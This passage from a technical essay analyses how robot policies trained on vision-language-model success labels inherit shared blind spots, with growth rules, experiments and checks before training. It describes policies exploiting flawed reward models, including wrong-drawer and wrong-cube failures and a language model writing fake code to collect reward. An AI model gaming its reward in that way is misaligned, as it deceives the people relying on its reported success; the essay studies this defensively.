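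Resampling the episodes with replacement and recalculating $k$ each time gives a confidence interval. If several episodes come from the same scene, the resampling should draw whole scenes rather than single episodes, because repeated attempts at the same arrangement of cubes are not independent.

### Separating shared errors from leniency and difficulty

Even a well-measured overlap doesn't show that a shared backbone caused it. Guru and colleagues ran three policies with different architectures in the same 1,000 simulated scenes. All three succeeded in 38 scenes, compared with about 5.5 expected if their successes were independent. Some scenes were evidently easier for all three policies. The researchers suspect that the policies' weaknesses come largely from the robot dataset all three were trained on.

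A crossed design can separate these explanations. It uses policies A and B from two model families, with one labeler from each family, and both labelers judge the failures of both policies. These are invented false acceptance rates:

| | Labeler A | Labeler B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of policy A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Failures of policy B | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Labeler A accepts far more of policy A's failures than of policy B's, but policy A's failures may simply be harder to see. It also accepts more of policy A's failures than labeler B does, but it may simply be more lenient. The interaction removes both explanations:

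$$0.30 - 0.20 - 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.16.$$

A labeler that is equally lenient everywhere raises both rates in its column, and failures that are equally hard for both labelers raise both rates in a row. Both effects cancel out of the interaction. Labeler A accepts 10 percentage points more of policy A's failures than labeler B does, and 6 points fewer of policy B's, so the interaction is 16 points. The two related pairs have an average rate of 0.27 and the two unrelated pairs 0.19, so being related adds about 8 points per pair, half of the interaction.

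With 150 failures behind each rate and a separate sample for each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30(0.70)+0.20(0.80)+0.18(0.82)+0.24(0.76)}{150}} \approx 0.07.$$

The 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.29, which suggests an effect, but its size could be anywhere from trivial to very large. Halving the standard error would take four times as many failures.

It is much better to have both labelers judge the same episodes. This takes 300 failures instead of 600, and neither labeler can get an easier sample by chance. The estimate is usually more precise as well, because both labelers tend to accept the same difficult episodes, and these shared errors cancel in the comparison. If both accept the same 20 of policy A's 150 failures and the same 17 of policy B's, the interaction is still 0.16, but its standard error falls to about 0.05. The formula above no longer applies, since it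 assumes independent samples. The standard error has to be calculated from the difference between the two verdicts on each episode, or by resampling whole scenes with both verdicts attached.

A labeler's leniency and the difficulty of a policy's failures may multiply instead of adding. If labeler A accepts 40% of policy A's failures and 20% of policy B's, and labeler B accepts 20% and 10%, each labeler accepts twice as many of policy A's failures. By that ratio, neither labeler favours the policy that shares its model, but the interaction is still 0.10. Repeating the calculation with odds is therefore a useful check. In the main example, the odds of acceptance give a ratio of about 2.5, where 1 would mean no interaction, so the conclusion holds on both scales.

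The closest published use of this design concerns language models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from all four. When they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had a bias score of 0.076. Subtracting a judge's support for the other families from its support for its own made Qwen appear strongly biased (0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004), because this mostly measured how good each family's answers were. Comparing judges on the same answers took only one subtraction because each judge had to choose between two answers and so couldn't be lenient to both. A robot labeler can accept every episode, so the robot version requires two subtractions.

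With more than two families, a regression can do the same job. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated each judge's leniency, the quality of the answers, and any favouring of the judge's own family. They needed human scores as an independent measure of quality. In a robot test, ground truth takes that role, and a simple model for failed episodes would be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha_l + \beta_{p,c} + \lambda s_{l,p}.$$

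Here $\alpha_l$ is the leniency of labeler $l$, $\beta_{p,c}$ is how hard it is to detect policy $p$'s failures from cause $c$, and $s_{l,p}$ is 1 if the labeler and policy are related and 0 otherwise. The parameter of interest, $\lambda$, is the extra acceptance when they are related. It may well be close to zero. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) removed similar effects from judges' scores and found no preference for models from the judges' own families.

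In robotics, Guru and colleagues have published a table with nearly the form needed to measure this overlap, though they were asking a different question. Four VLMs, including Molmo2, sorted attempts by three policies, including MolmoAct2, into the five outcome categories. *MolmoAct2* (2026) says the MolmoAct2 policy started from a specialised version of Molmo2.

| Judge | π0.5 | DreamZero | MolmoAct2 |
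|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 27.9% | 37.4% | 19.4% |
| Average of the other three | 47.2% | 53.4% | 47.3% |

Molmo2 was least accurate on the related policy, MolmoAct2. Its accuracy there was 8.5 points lower than on π0.5, while the other judges were, on average, equally accurate on both. However, with 200 attempts per policy, the standard error of that difference is roughly 5 points. The table also doesn't show how many failures each judge labeled as successes, and Molmo2 did badly on every policy. The result is a hint that the full experiment would be worth running, and the recordings for it may already exist.

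A labeler can be unsafe even when the interaction is zero. If both labelers accept 60% of each policy's wrong-object failures, for example, the interaction is zero but most of those failures still enter the training data. The false acceptance rates measure how often a labeler accepts failures, and the interaction estimates how much of that comes from pairing the labeler with a policy built on a related model.

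### How a shared error escapes the test

Agreement between the policy and the labeler doesn't necessarily confirm success, because a shared misreading can make the policy stop as though it has finished and the labeler answer "success". Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) describes robot experiments in which three VLMs rated the attempts, and the researchers kept the two whose ratings agreed most. Those two could also be the ones that share the most errors. The researchers also reported results from a separate success classifier, which is a useful safeguard.

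Small samples also cause false reassurance. If a labeler accepts none of 30 wrong-object failures, its false acceptance rate could still be almost 10%. If only 5% of a policy's failures involve the wrong object, it takes about 3,000 failures to collect 150 such cases. Staging scenes with similar objects is quicker, but the results shouldn't be presented as the rate in normal operation.

Unclear success criteria can create an overlap that has nothing to do with perception. Suppose the cube ends up on the block but hangs halfway over the edge. If the person recording outcomes calls this a failure and both models accept it, it counts as a shared error, though the models may only have applied a looser standard. Navasardyan and colleagues left out attempts that their sources rated as suboptimal, partial or nearly complete, which makes sense for a benchmark, but a training loop has to label such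 attempts. It is better to write down the criterion in advance, put unresolved cases in their own category, and calculate the overlap with and without them.

The recorded outcome can also be wrong, like the faulty exam keys that Bradley found. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions in a set of 1,500 on which all the usable model answers agreed but contradicted the answer key. It treats these as cases for people to check first, not as proof that the key is wrong, because models often share errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) checked six science problems on which all four of its models had been marked wrong. On four of the problems, the models had made real mistakes because of a common convention or assumption.

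If people check only the episodes on which two models disagree, they will miss every error the models share, because two models that give the same wrong yes-or-no answer agree. Disagreement does help to find other errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) points out that a model's own confidence can't show whether that confidence is justified, so a second model offers an outside view.

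In the 100-episode example, the labeler and the backbone disagree on 21 episodes. Checking those 21 episodes finds 8 of the labeler's 20 errors and misses the other 12, which the backbone shares. Someone who assumed the remaining 79 labels were correct would put the labeler's error rate at 8% instead of 20%.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives an example, from text rather than robot data, of how checking only the items on which labelers disagree can miss most of a model's errors. A second labeler from another model family disagreed with the reference labels on 37 of 1,065 test items. A model called Laya was wrong on 39.9% of those items and 12.2% of the rest, but the disputed items contained only about 15 of its 140 errors. An audit of the disputed items would have missed the other 89%, though the labelers didn't necessarily share those errors with Laya.

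A random sample of accepted episodes doesn't have this gap. In filtered imitation, the share of failures in that sample estimates how much of the new training data is wrong. Reviewers can examine disagreements and high-risk scenes more often, as long as they record how likely each episode was to be selected and weight the results accordingly. They also have to check some episodes where every model agrees and nothing looks suspicious.

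## What training does with failures the labeler accepts

A false acceptance does harm only once the policy trains on it. The harm then depends on the proportion of bad episodes in the batch, so 80 bad episodes matter far more among 100 good ones than among 10,000.

### A growth rule for filtered imitation

Let $p(c)$ be the share of attempts that end in outcome $c$, such as a success or a wrong-object failure, and let $a(c)$ be the share of those attempts that the labeler accepts. The outcome's share of the accepted data is then

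$$p'(c) = \frac{p(c)\,a(c)}{\bar a}, \qquad \bar a = \sum_k p(k)\,a(k),$$

where $\bar a$ is the labeler's average acceptance rate over all attempts. In an ideal refit, the retrained policy produces each outcome as often as it appears in that data, so $p'(c)$ is also the outcome's share in the next round. A failure type therefore becomes more common whenever the labeler accepts it more often than the average attempt. The labeler doesn't have to prefer it to success. *Spend Wisely* (2025) analyses the same kind of loop for generative models in general, keeping each sample with a probability equal to its reward.

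Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts, of which 700 succeed, 100 fail because the policy misperceives the scene, and 200 fail in other ways. The labeler accepts 95% of the successes, 80% of the misperception failures and 5% of the other failures. That leaves 665, 80 and 10 episodes, or 755 in total. After one round, true success is 88.1% and misperception failures have grown from 10% to 10.6%, because their 80% acceptance rate is above the 75.5% average. In the next round, the average rises to 92.2%, which is above 80%, so misperception failures fall to 9.2% and success reaches 90.7%.

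Suppose a second labeler also accepts 95% of successes and 30% of failures overall, but accepts both kinds of failure equally often. At the start, each labeler labels 875 of the 1,000 attempts correctly and accepts 90 failures.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors concentrated on misperception** | | | |
| Success | 70.0% | 88.1% | 90.7% |
| Misperception failures | 10.0% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
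| Other failures | 20.0% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Failures the labeler accepts | 30% | 72% | 79% |
| **Errors spread evenly** | | | |
| Success | 70.0% | 88.1% | 95.9% |
| Misperception failures | 10.0% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Other failures | 20.0% | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| Failures the labeler accepts | 30% | 30% | 30% |

These labelers couldn't be distinguished by an accuracy test before training or by the success rate after one round. The first labeler's false acceptance rate then rises to 79%, although the labeler hasn't changed, because the policy has stopped producing the failures that this labeler catches.

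Over many rounds, the ratio of a failure type to successes matters more than its share. Guan and colleagues point out that this ratio, unlike the share, grows only if the labeler accepts the failure more often than it accepts successes. In that case, the failure would eventually take over. In the example, each round multiplies the ratio by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so the ratio halves in about four rounds. With the evenly spread errors, it falls by two-thirds every round.

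The rule has no term for the backbone, so a shared backbone matters only if it makes $p(c)$ and $a(c)$ high for the same kind of failure.

### What the rule leaves out

The example treats all attempts as one pool, but a policy that looks at the scene can behave differently in different scenes. Suppose all 100 misperception failures come from 200 attempts with a near-red cube on the table, and the policy stacks the right cube in the other 100. The labeler accepts 95 of the correct stacks and 80 of the wrong ones. If the policy learns separately for each kind of scene, it will stack the wrong cube in 45.7% of attempts with a near-red cube, down from 50%. Misperception failures then fall to 9.1% of all attempts instead of rising to 10.6%. Whether training makes a failure more or less common depends on how often the labeler accepts it compared with the outcomes that could replace it.

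The example also assumes that the labeler keeps accepting 80% of misperception failures. But a labeler usually gives the same verdict on the same images, so 80% may mean that it always accepts four out of five kinds of misperception failure and never the fifth. Training then removes the fifth kind, and the labeler accepts all the misperception failures that remain. If the labeler were this consistent about every outcome, and the policy reproduced exactly what it copied, the labeler would accept every attempt from the second round on and success would stay at 88.1%. If the labeler's errors are random, the policy has no pattern to copy, so the labeler keeps rejecting most failures and further rounds keep helping.

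Many loops also keep their original demonstrations in the training data, as Zhou and colleagues did when they retrained their policy. If correct demonstrations made up half the training data in the example, misperception failures would make up 5.3% of the data after the first round instead of 10.6%. Keeping the demonstrations helps only if they include the scenes that cause the confusion. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) gives another reason to keep outside data. It shows that when a model is repeatedly retrained only on its own selected samples, the process converges but the samples lose their variety.

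### Moving the labeler's errors to other episodes

Guan and colleagues tested whether it matters which failures a labeler accepts when the number it accepts is the same. Their simulated arm had to either place a red cube in a tray or stack it on a green cube. Two VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, judged both tasks from a low front camera and from an oblique one, which makes eight settings. In each of six rounds, the arm made 100 attempts, and the team refitted the arm's controller to the attempts the VLM accepted.

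In the control version, the researchers shuffled the VLM's verdicts among the true successes and, separately, among the true failures. Each batch kept the same numbers of correct and false acceptances, but the false acceptances now fell on random failures. After training, the researchers ran 500 new attempts with each version and counted the types of failure that an earlier test had identified as the VLM's weak spots. In one setting, that test had found no weak spot, so they counted cubes still in the gripper for comparison.

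| VLM, task and camera | Failures counted | Original verdicts | Shuffled verdicts | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tray, front | Cube behind the tray | 15.4% | 1.2% | 14.2 (6.0 to 21.4) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tray, oblique | Cube at the edge or still held | 16.0% | 10.0% | 6.0 (4.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stack, oblique | Cube still held | 5.6% | 2.0% | 3.6 (1.6 to 5.6) |
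| Qwen3-VL-8B, stack, oblique | Cube still held | 5.6% | 2.4% | 3.2 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, stack, front | Cube behind the goal or still held | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1.6 (−1.4 to 5.4) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tray, oblique | Cube at the edge or still held | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stack, front | Cube behind the goal | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.6) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tray, front (no weak spot found) | Cube still held | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.2 (−3.2 to 3.2) |

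Concentrated errors clearly left more failures behind in four settings, and the results in the other four are compatible with no effect. Each setting had only five independent runs, and the intervals are not adjusted for the eight comparisons. The two versions also diverge after the first round because each produces its own next batch, so the shuffling matches the error counts within a batch but not over the whole run.

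The largest effect is close to what the growth rule suggests. In the earlier test, Qwen3-VL-8B had accepted all 17 failures with the cube behind the tray and all 51 successes seen from the front camera. When acceptance rates are equal, the ratio of this failure to success stays constant, and both become more common as other failures disappear. In an earlier run of the experiment, this was the only one of the seven settings with a known blind spot where the failures affected by it became more common than before training, by 7.8 points. In the other six, they fell by 2.2 to 14.6 points, though the blind spot usually slowed their decline.

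The rule predicted poorly when Guan and colleagues applied it over all the rounds with acceptance rates fixed at their values from the earlier test. For Qwen3.8-27B judging the tray from the oblique camera, it predicted that 0.3% of final attempts would be the failures in question, but the actual figure was 16.0%. In the earlier test, the VLM had accepted those failures 0.45 times as often as successes. On the policy's own attempts, that ratio was 0.82 before training and 0.97 late in training. In another setting, the ratio fell instead, from 0.71 in the test to 0.07 on the policy's first attempts. The rule is therefore best used to predict one round ahead, with acceptance rates from the current policy's own attempts.

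The team also ran a pilot that replaced the scripted controller with a diffusion policy, a neural network that produces movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. One round of filtering raised its success rate from 77.5% to 97.5% with the simulator's labels, 97.0% with Qwen3-VL-8B's labels and 93.5% with randomly selected episodes. This policy had failed by holding on to the cube in only 3 of 500 attempts, so the labeler had few chances to accept that kind of failure. Because the pilot was a single run, it only illustrates that a flawed labeler can work nearly as well as correct labels if the policy rarely fails in ways the labeler tends to miss.

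### When the policy trains towards a score

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, studied which outcomes become more common when reinforcement learning trains a policy towards a labeler's scores. Their analysis starts from a standard set-up in which the policy also pays a penalty for moving away from its initial version. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the initial policy's probability of producing attempt $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

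$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Adding up all attempts with outcome $c$ gives

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

This rule has the same form as the one for filtered imitation, with an exponential of the score in place of the acceptance rate. If the penalty is strong, the policy changes little, and an outcome becomes more common when its average score is above the average for all attempts. If the penalty is weak, the highest scores largely determine which outcomes become more common.

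In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt was a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer out further and failed the task. Robometer, a reward model built on a VLM, scored attempts by estimating the probability of success from eight video frames. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table gives the average change after training, in percentage points.

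| Policy trained on | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own measure of the drawer's opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, all three would have looked good. Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test. For a success and a failure picked at random from the initial policy's attempts, Robometer gives the success the higher score 85% of the time. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, that drops to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is high because 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds, mostly attempts that achieved little and scored close to zero.

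Those other failures also explain why successes and wrong-object failures rose together. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. Because both scored well above average, training made both more common and attempts that achieved little less common. A further study with a different initial policy compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five runs, 302 other failures turned into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures.

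Robometer erred because it misread the instruction. When the team changed "middle drawer" to "top drawer" and scored the same videos again, the attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher. When the team changed the instruction to picking up a cup, all the scores were close to zero. Robometer evidently recognized that the task involved opening a drawer, but not which one. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

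However, the policy shared no backbone with either reward model. It was a diffusion policy trained for this one task, with its own image encoder. The experiment is therefore the clearest evidence that a loop can teach a robot to act on the wrong object without a shared backbone, but it can't show how much worse the problem would be with one.

Training can also lower the success rate. In a more restricted version of the drawer task, training only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns for the diffusion policy to start from, which let it concentrate on the few that Robometer scored highest. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In this restricted version, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with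 only 73% of successes. Filtered imitation would retrain the policy on only the attempts that passed. If each retrained policy exactly reproduced the mix of outcomes in those attempts, the ratio of wrong-object failures to successes would grow by about 22% each round.

### A wrong cube for the wrong reason

Luo and colleagues' second task closely resembles the red cube example. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a near-red cube beside it. Half the demonstrations used to train the initial policy showed the near-red cube being stacked, and the policy had learned to choose between the cubes mainly by position.

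Robometer's scores also depended on position. When the robot stacked a cube from the second of two positions, the average score was 0.73 for the correct red cube and 0.67 for the near-red one. From the first position, the averages were 0.55 and 0.52. So when the red cube was in the first position and the near-red cube was in the second, a wrong stack scored higher on average (0.67) than a correct one (0.55). The researchers predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase in this arrangement, and the rate rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero both when the two cubes swapped places and in a third arrangement, where training mixed near-red cubes with blue ones.

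Robometer scored the correct cube slightly higher when the position was the same, but its bias towards one position was stronger. The policy also selected cubes by position, so the two models' biases combined to produce what looks like a colour error. An engineer who saw only the first arrangement would probably conclude that Robometer couldn't distinguish the two reds.

The drawer result also held on a real robot. The policies trained in simulation ran on a physical arm without further training, with 120 trials for each kind of reward. Training with Robometer raised success from 10.8% to 17.5%, but it also raised wrong-object failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Training with the simulator's measure of task completion gave 20.0% success and 10.0% wrong-object failures. The difference in wrong-object failures is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25.

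### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that needs only the initial policy:

1. Run the initial policy once on a set of test scenes.
2. Record whether each attempt was a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

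The team's prediction held in all nine studies, and in seven of them the team made it before training. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, which is few enough for a person to label the outcomes by hand on a real robot. When the team scored the initial policy's videos from the physical arm, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given a warning there too.

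The last step takes some judgment because the right comparison depends on what the policy would do instead of the failure. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the team compared such failures with all attempts. In the stacking task, the policy was choosing between two cubes, so the team compared wrong stacks with correct ones. Comparing them with all attempts would have raised a false alarm for the swapped arrangement, where wrong stacks scored 0.52 and the average attempt scored 0.34. When a policy handles many tasks, it may be hard to tell what it would do instead of the failure.

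For filtered imitation, the same check works with acceptance rates in place of average scores. It should come before any decision about how hard to train, because gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures in the drawer task. These failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its initial version, so stopping early would have given up much of the gain in success. Changing the reward worked, such as by scoring images in which the simulator had put back any object the instruction didn't name.

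### When a model rewards itself

Experiments with language models help show which labeling errors a policy can learn to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using a checker that had the right answers, and added errors to its verdicts. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly affected the final result. When the checker consistently rejected right answers in a particular format, the effect was similar, because the model learned to avoid that format.

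Consistently accepting certain wrong answers was much worse. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about the 50th training step. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from and stopped improving too early. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "python", the model began to write imitation computer code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. One lopsided pattern of errors made accuracy collapse, while a symmetrical version with more errors only limited the improvement.

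*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that provide their own reward, the closest language-model counterpart to a robot loop in which the same weights label the data and underlie the policy. In a common version, the model answers a question several times and treats its most frequent answer as correct. Suppose 8 of 16 answers agree on the same wrong result and 4 are right. The vote rewards the 8 wrong answers and not the 4 right ones, so 12 of the 16 rewards are wrong. The more confident the model is in a wrong answer, the more reward that answer gets.

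Tan and colleagues call this policy–reward coupling and measure it as

$$1-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left|r_i-\tilde r_i\right|,$$

where $G$ is the number of answers to a question, $r_i$ is the reward that training actually uses for answer $i$, and $\tilde r_i$ is the reward the model would have given that answer by itself. A value of 1 means that the reward only repeats the model's opinion. In experiments with artificial errors, mistakes that followed the model's own predictions did more harm than the same amount of independent error. Coupling isn't always bad, though. Where the model's most frequent answer was right, stronger coupling improved learning.

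The team also corrected some of the false rewards during training to see which mattered. With majority voting and no corrections, a small model reached 57.6% on arithmetic. Correcting 10% of the false acceptances raised this to 66.6%, correcting half raised it to 83.1%, and correcting all raised it to 96.0%. Correcting every false rejection raised it only to 74.8%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because majority voting can never produce more false rejections than false acceptances. But false acceptances were also more harmful in the experiments with artificial errors, where total error was the same.

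In another test, training a 7-billion-parameter model with its own grades lowered its average score on six mathematics tests from 25.7% to 13.4%, while training with the correct answers raised it to 38.9%. Majority voting raised it to 33.0%. On the simpler arithmetic task, self-grading raised the small model's accuracy from 41.5% to 48.3%. So a model can learn from its own grades, but how well this works varies a lot with the task and the method.

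A robot labeler should normally be less tightly coupled to its policy than this, because it judges the outcome of an action rather than the model's answer to a question. The robot can also fail for physical reasons unrelated to how either model interprets the scene. The language results are most relevant when both models misread the scene, since seeing the outcome doesn't help a labeler that mistakes the orange-red cube for the red one.

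### How the problem shows during training

In the worst cases, the labeler accepts more and more attempts while the robot never succeeds. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a VLM's success labels as the reward. The reward rose, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs. The VLM often labeled an attempt a success when the robot had only picked up the nut.

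*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares reported success with true success to separate two problems. If reported success is high and true success is low, the policy is exploiting the labeler. If both are low, the labeler isn't giving the policy enough to learn from. When robots learned new tasks from scratch with GPT-5 or Gemini models as the reward, exploitation was the main problem.

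A small gap between the reported and true success rates is not evidence that a labeler is working well. In the example with 1,000 attempts, the labeler with one blind spot initially reports 75.5% success when the true rate is 70%. After two rounds, it reports 93.6% when the true rate is 90.7%. The gap has shrunk, but almost all the remaining failures are now ones the labeler can't recognise. The labeler with evenly spread errors reports 92.3% at that point, below the true 95.9%, because it still rejects one success in twenty.

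A better sign is a failure type that persists while others disappear. In the example, misperception causes a third of all failures at the start, 89% after one round and 99% after two. The drawer task showed a milder version of this, with wrong-object failures rising from 17% of all failures to 34% after training with Robometer. But they also rose to 23% after training with the simulator's measure of completion, because there were fewer failures of other kinds, so some persistence is normal even with perfect labels.

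A rising false acceptance rate is no more conclusive. In Guan and colleagues' tray experiment, it rose even when the policy trained only on true successes, probably because of how the controller worked. The controller always had at least a 2% chance of not releasing the cube over the tray, and it used the same height setting whether it released or not. As training favoured lower releases, the cubes it failed to release also hung lower, behind the tray's rim. This could happen without the policy and the VLM misreading anything in the same way.

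In simulation, a parallel training run with true labels helps separate these explanations. If a failure type persists only in the run that uses the labeler, the labeler is at least partly responsible. On a real robot, the nearest equivalent is to have a person judge a random sample of new attempts after each round and sort the failures by cause. If a failure type makes up 10% of 200 sampled attempts, the standard error of that rate is about 2 points. That is too coarse to detect a rise from 10.0% to 10.6%, but enough to notice that other failures have dropped from 20% to 1% while this one has barely changed.

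## Choosing a labeler from the same or a different model family

The obvious labeler for a policy built from a VLM is the same VLM. The team already runs it, may have trained it on the robot's data, and probably picked it because it was the best model available. But this labeler starts out misreading whatever the policy's backbone misreads. A labeler from another family might catch those failures, or it might miss them too and be worse at everything else.

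### What sharing a model can offer

The best argument for building the labeler from the policy's backbone is accuracy. If that backbone is also the strongest model available for judging robot attempts, the labeler may accept fewer failures caused by misperception than one built from a weaker model in another family, even though it shares the policy's weakness. A strong backbone can also leave the labeler fewer such failures to catch, because the policy misreads fewer scenes.

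Training a model to estimate task progress may also help it control a robot. Zhai and colleagues gave their 8-billion-parameter VLAC model about 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks and then measured how well it controlled the robot. A version that had first learned to estimate task progress succeeded in 75% of attempts on average. A version without that training succeeded in 16% and never succeeded on three of the five tasks. The second version's movements still looked reasonable, but it failed to track how far the task had progressed. For example, it would go on to place a bowl it had never picked up.

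That effect is large, but it comes from learning to estimate progress, not from being labeled by a model from the same family, since the test involved no labeler. When the team used a critic to train policies on real robots, the critic was a separate model. Developers could therefore train their policy to estimate progress, keep most of this benefit, and still have a model from another family label the data.

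Sharing demonstrations, as in the PaLI loop, is similar. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that their reward is higher in situations where the demonstrators usually went on to finish the task quickly, which keeps the robot close to what the demonstrations cover. This is useful, but a labeler with a different backbone can train on the same demonstrations.

Reusing the policy's checkpoint as the labeler is convenient, but it limits the labeler to a model small enough to keep up with the robot. A labeler doesn't need to be that fast. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that a loop like theirs could use a far larger model for the reward, or one that reasons at length before answering.

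### The PaLI comparison

The closest robot experiment comes from the same project. The team compared three reward models on the simulated version of its block-pushing task. All three had PaLI's architecture and learned from the same robot demonstrations, but they started from different weights:

- **PaLI** had already trained on images and text together.
- **Uni-PaLI** combined a vision model and a language model that had each trained separately.
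- **Scratch** started from random weights.

The policies came from PaLI in every case, because policies built from the other two were much worse.

The PaLI reward model produced the best policies, followed by Uni-PaLI and then Scratch. With only 20% of the demonstrations, PaLI produced better policies than Uni-PaLI did with 80%. Scratch barely helped when demonstrations were scarce, and its results varied a lot between runs. In another test, models trained on real-robot data continued training in simulation. Their success rate rose from about 22% to 59% with the PaLI reward model, and much more slowly with Uni-PaLI.

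The labeler most closely related to the policy worked best, but it would probably have been the best labeler for any policy. Joint training on images and text teaches a model to connect words like "blue moon" to the right part of a picture, which a labeler needs for this task. Uni-PaLI lacked that training, so it would probably have judged any policy less accurately.

Uni-PaLI is also closer to an unfinished PaLI than to a model from another family, because PaLI itself began as a separately trained vision model and language model. To isolate the effect of sharing, the team would have needed a reward model from a different family that judged the same attempts as accurately as PaLI did.

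The comparison also provides little evidence about blind spots that affect the policy only late in training. The team stopped training when the success rate levelled off, and reports that training past the peak can lower it. The team suspects that the policy starts to over-optimise the reward, but doesn't establish the cause. A shared blind spot could contribute to the drop, but average success rates up to the peak wouldn't reveal that.

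### What a less similar model can add

A labeler can correct a policy only where the labeler is right and the policy is wrong. Goel and colleagues tested a version of this idea with language models. They paired each of four small labelers with each of three larger students and ran all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. In each pair, the small model learned the task and labeled new examples, and the larger model trained on those labels. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the labelers' 79.2%.

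Students gained more when their mistakes before training were less like the labeler's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Some of that correlation reflects the accuracy gap between labeler and student. After Goel and colleagues controlled for this gap, the correlation was −0.35, which means similarity accounts for about an eighth of the remaining variation in gains. The study doesn't establish that similarity caused this variation.

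To find out what the students had learned, the team trained two versions of each one, the first on the labeler's answers and the second on correct answers. On test questions that the labeler got right and the second version got wrong, the first version was right 42.2% of the time, so it had evidently picked up some of the labeler's abilities that the second version lacked. On questions that the labeler got wrong and the second version got right, the first version was right 71.9% of the time, so it didn't simply copy the labeler's mistakes.

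The labels in this experiment were answers the student could copy. A robot labeler has less opportunity to teach because it only judges what the policy has tried. If the policy stacks the near-red cube every time, a labeler that recognises the red cube will reject every attempt, and the policy will have no correct example to copy. A different labeler therefore helps most when the policy sometimes gets the scene right.

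### Same pretraining, same overrating

A 2023 study of language models, *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, shows how much two labelers can inherit from a shared pretraining run. The team pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times to score outputs, again changing only the seed. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size, all about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

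Next, one reward model picked the highest-scoring output from a large set, and the others scored its choice. These are the results for the largest models, which had 3 billion parameters:

| Reward model that scores the chosen output | Summaries (best of 64) | Assistant replies (best of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| The one that chose it | 2.88 | 2.29 |
| Others from the same pretraining run | 2.63 | 2.10 |
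| Others from different pretraining runs | 2.35 | 1.96 |
| Average score without any selection | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Every reward model scored the selected output above an average one, but the model that selected it scored it too high. For summaries, its score was 0.53 higher than the scores from reward models from different runs. Scores from reward models from the same run showed only 0.25 of that 0.53 gap, slightly less than half. For assistant replies, they showed about 60% of the gap. Anyone who checked the selected outputs with a second reward model from the same run would have seriously underestimated the problem. Even the scores from different runs may be too high, since all the reward models learned from the same human preferences.

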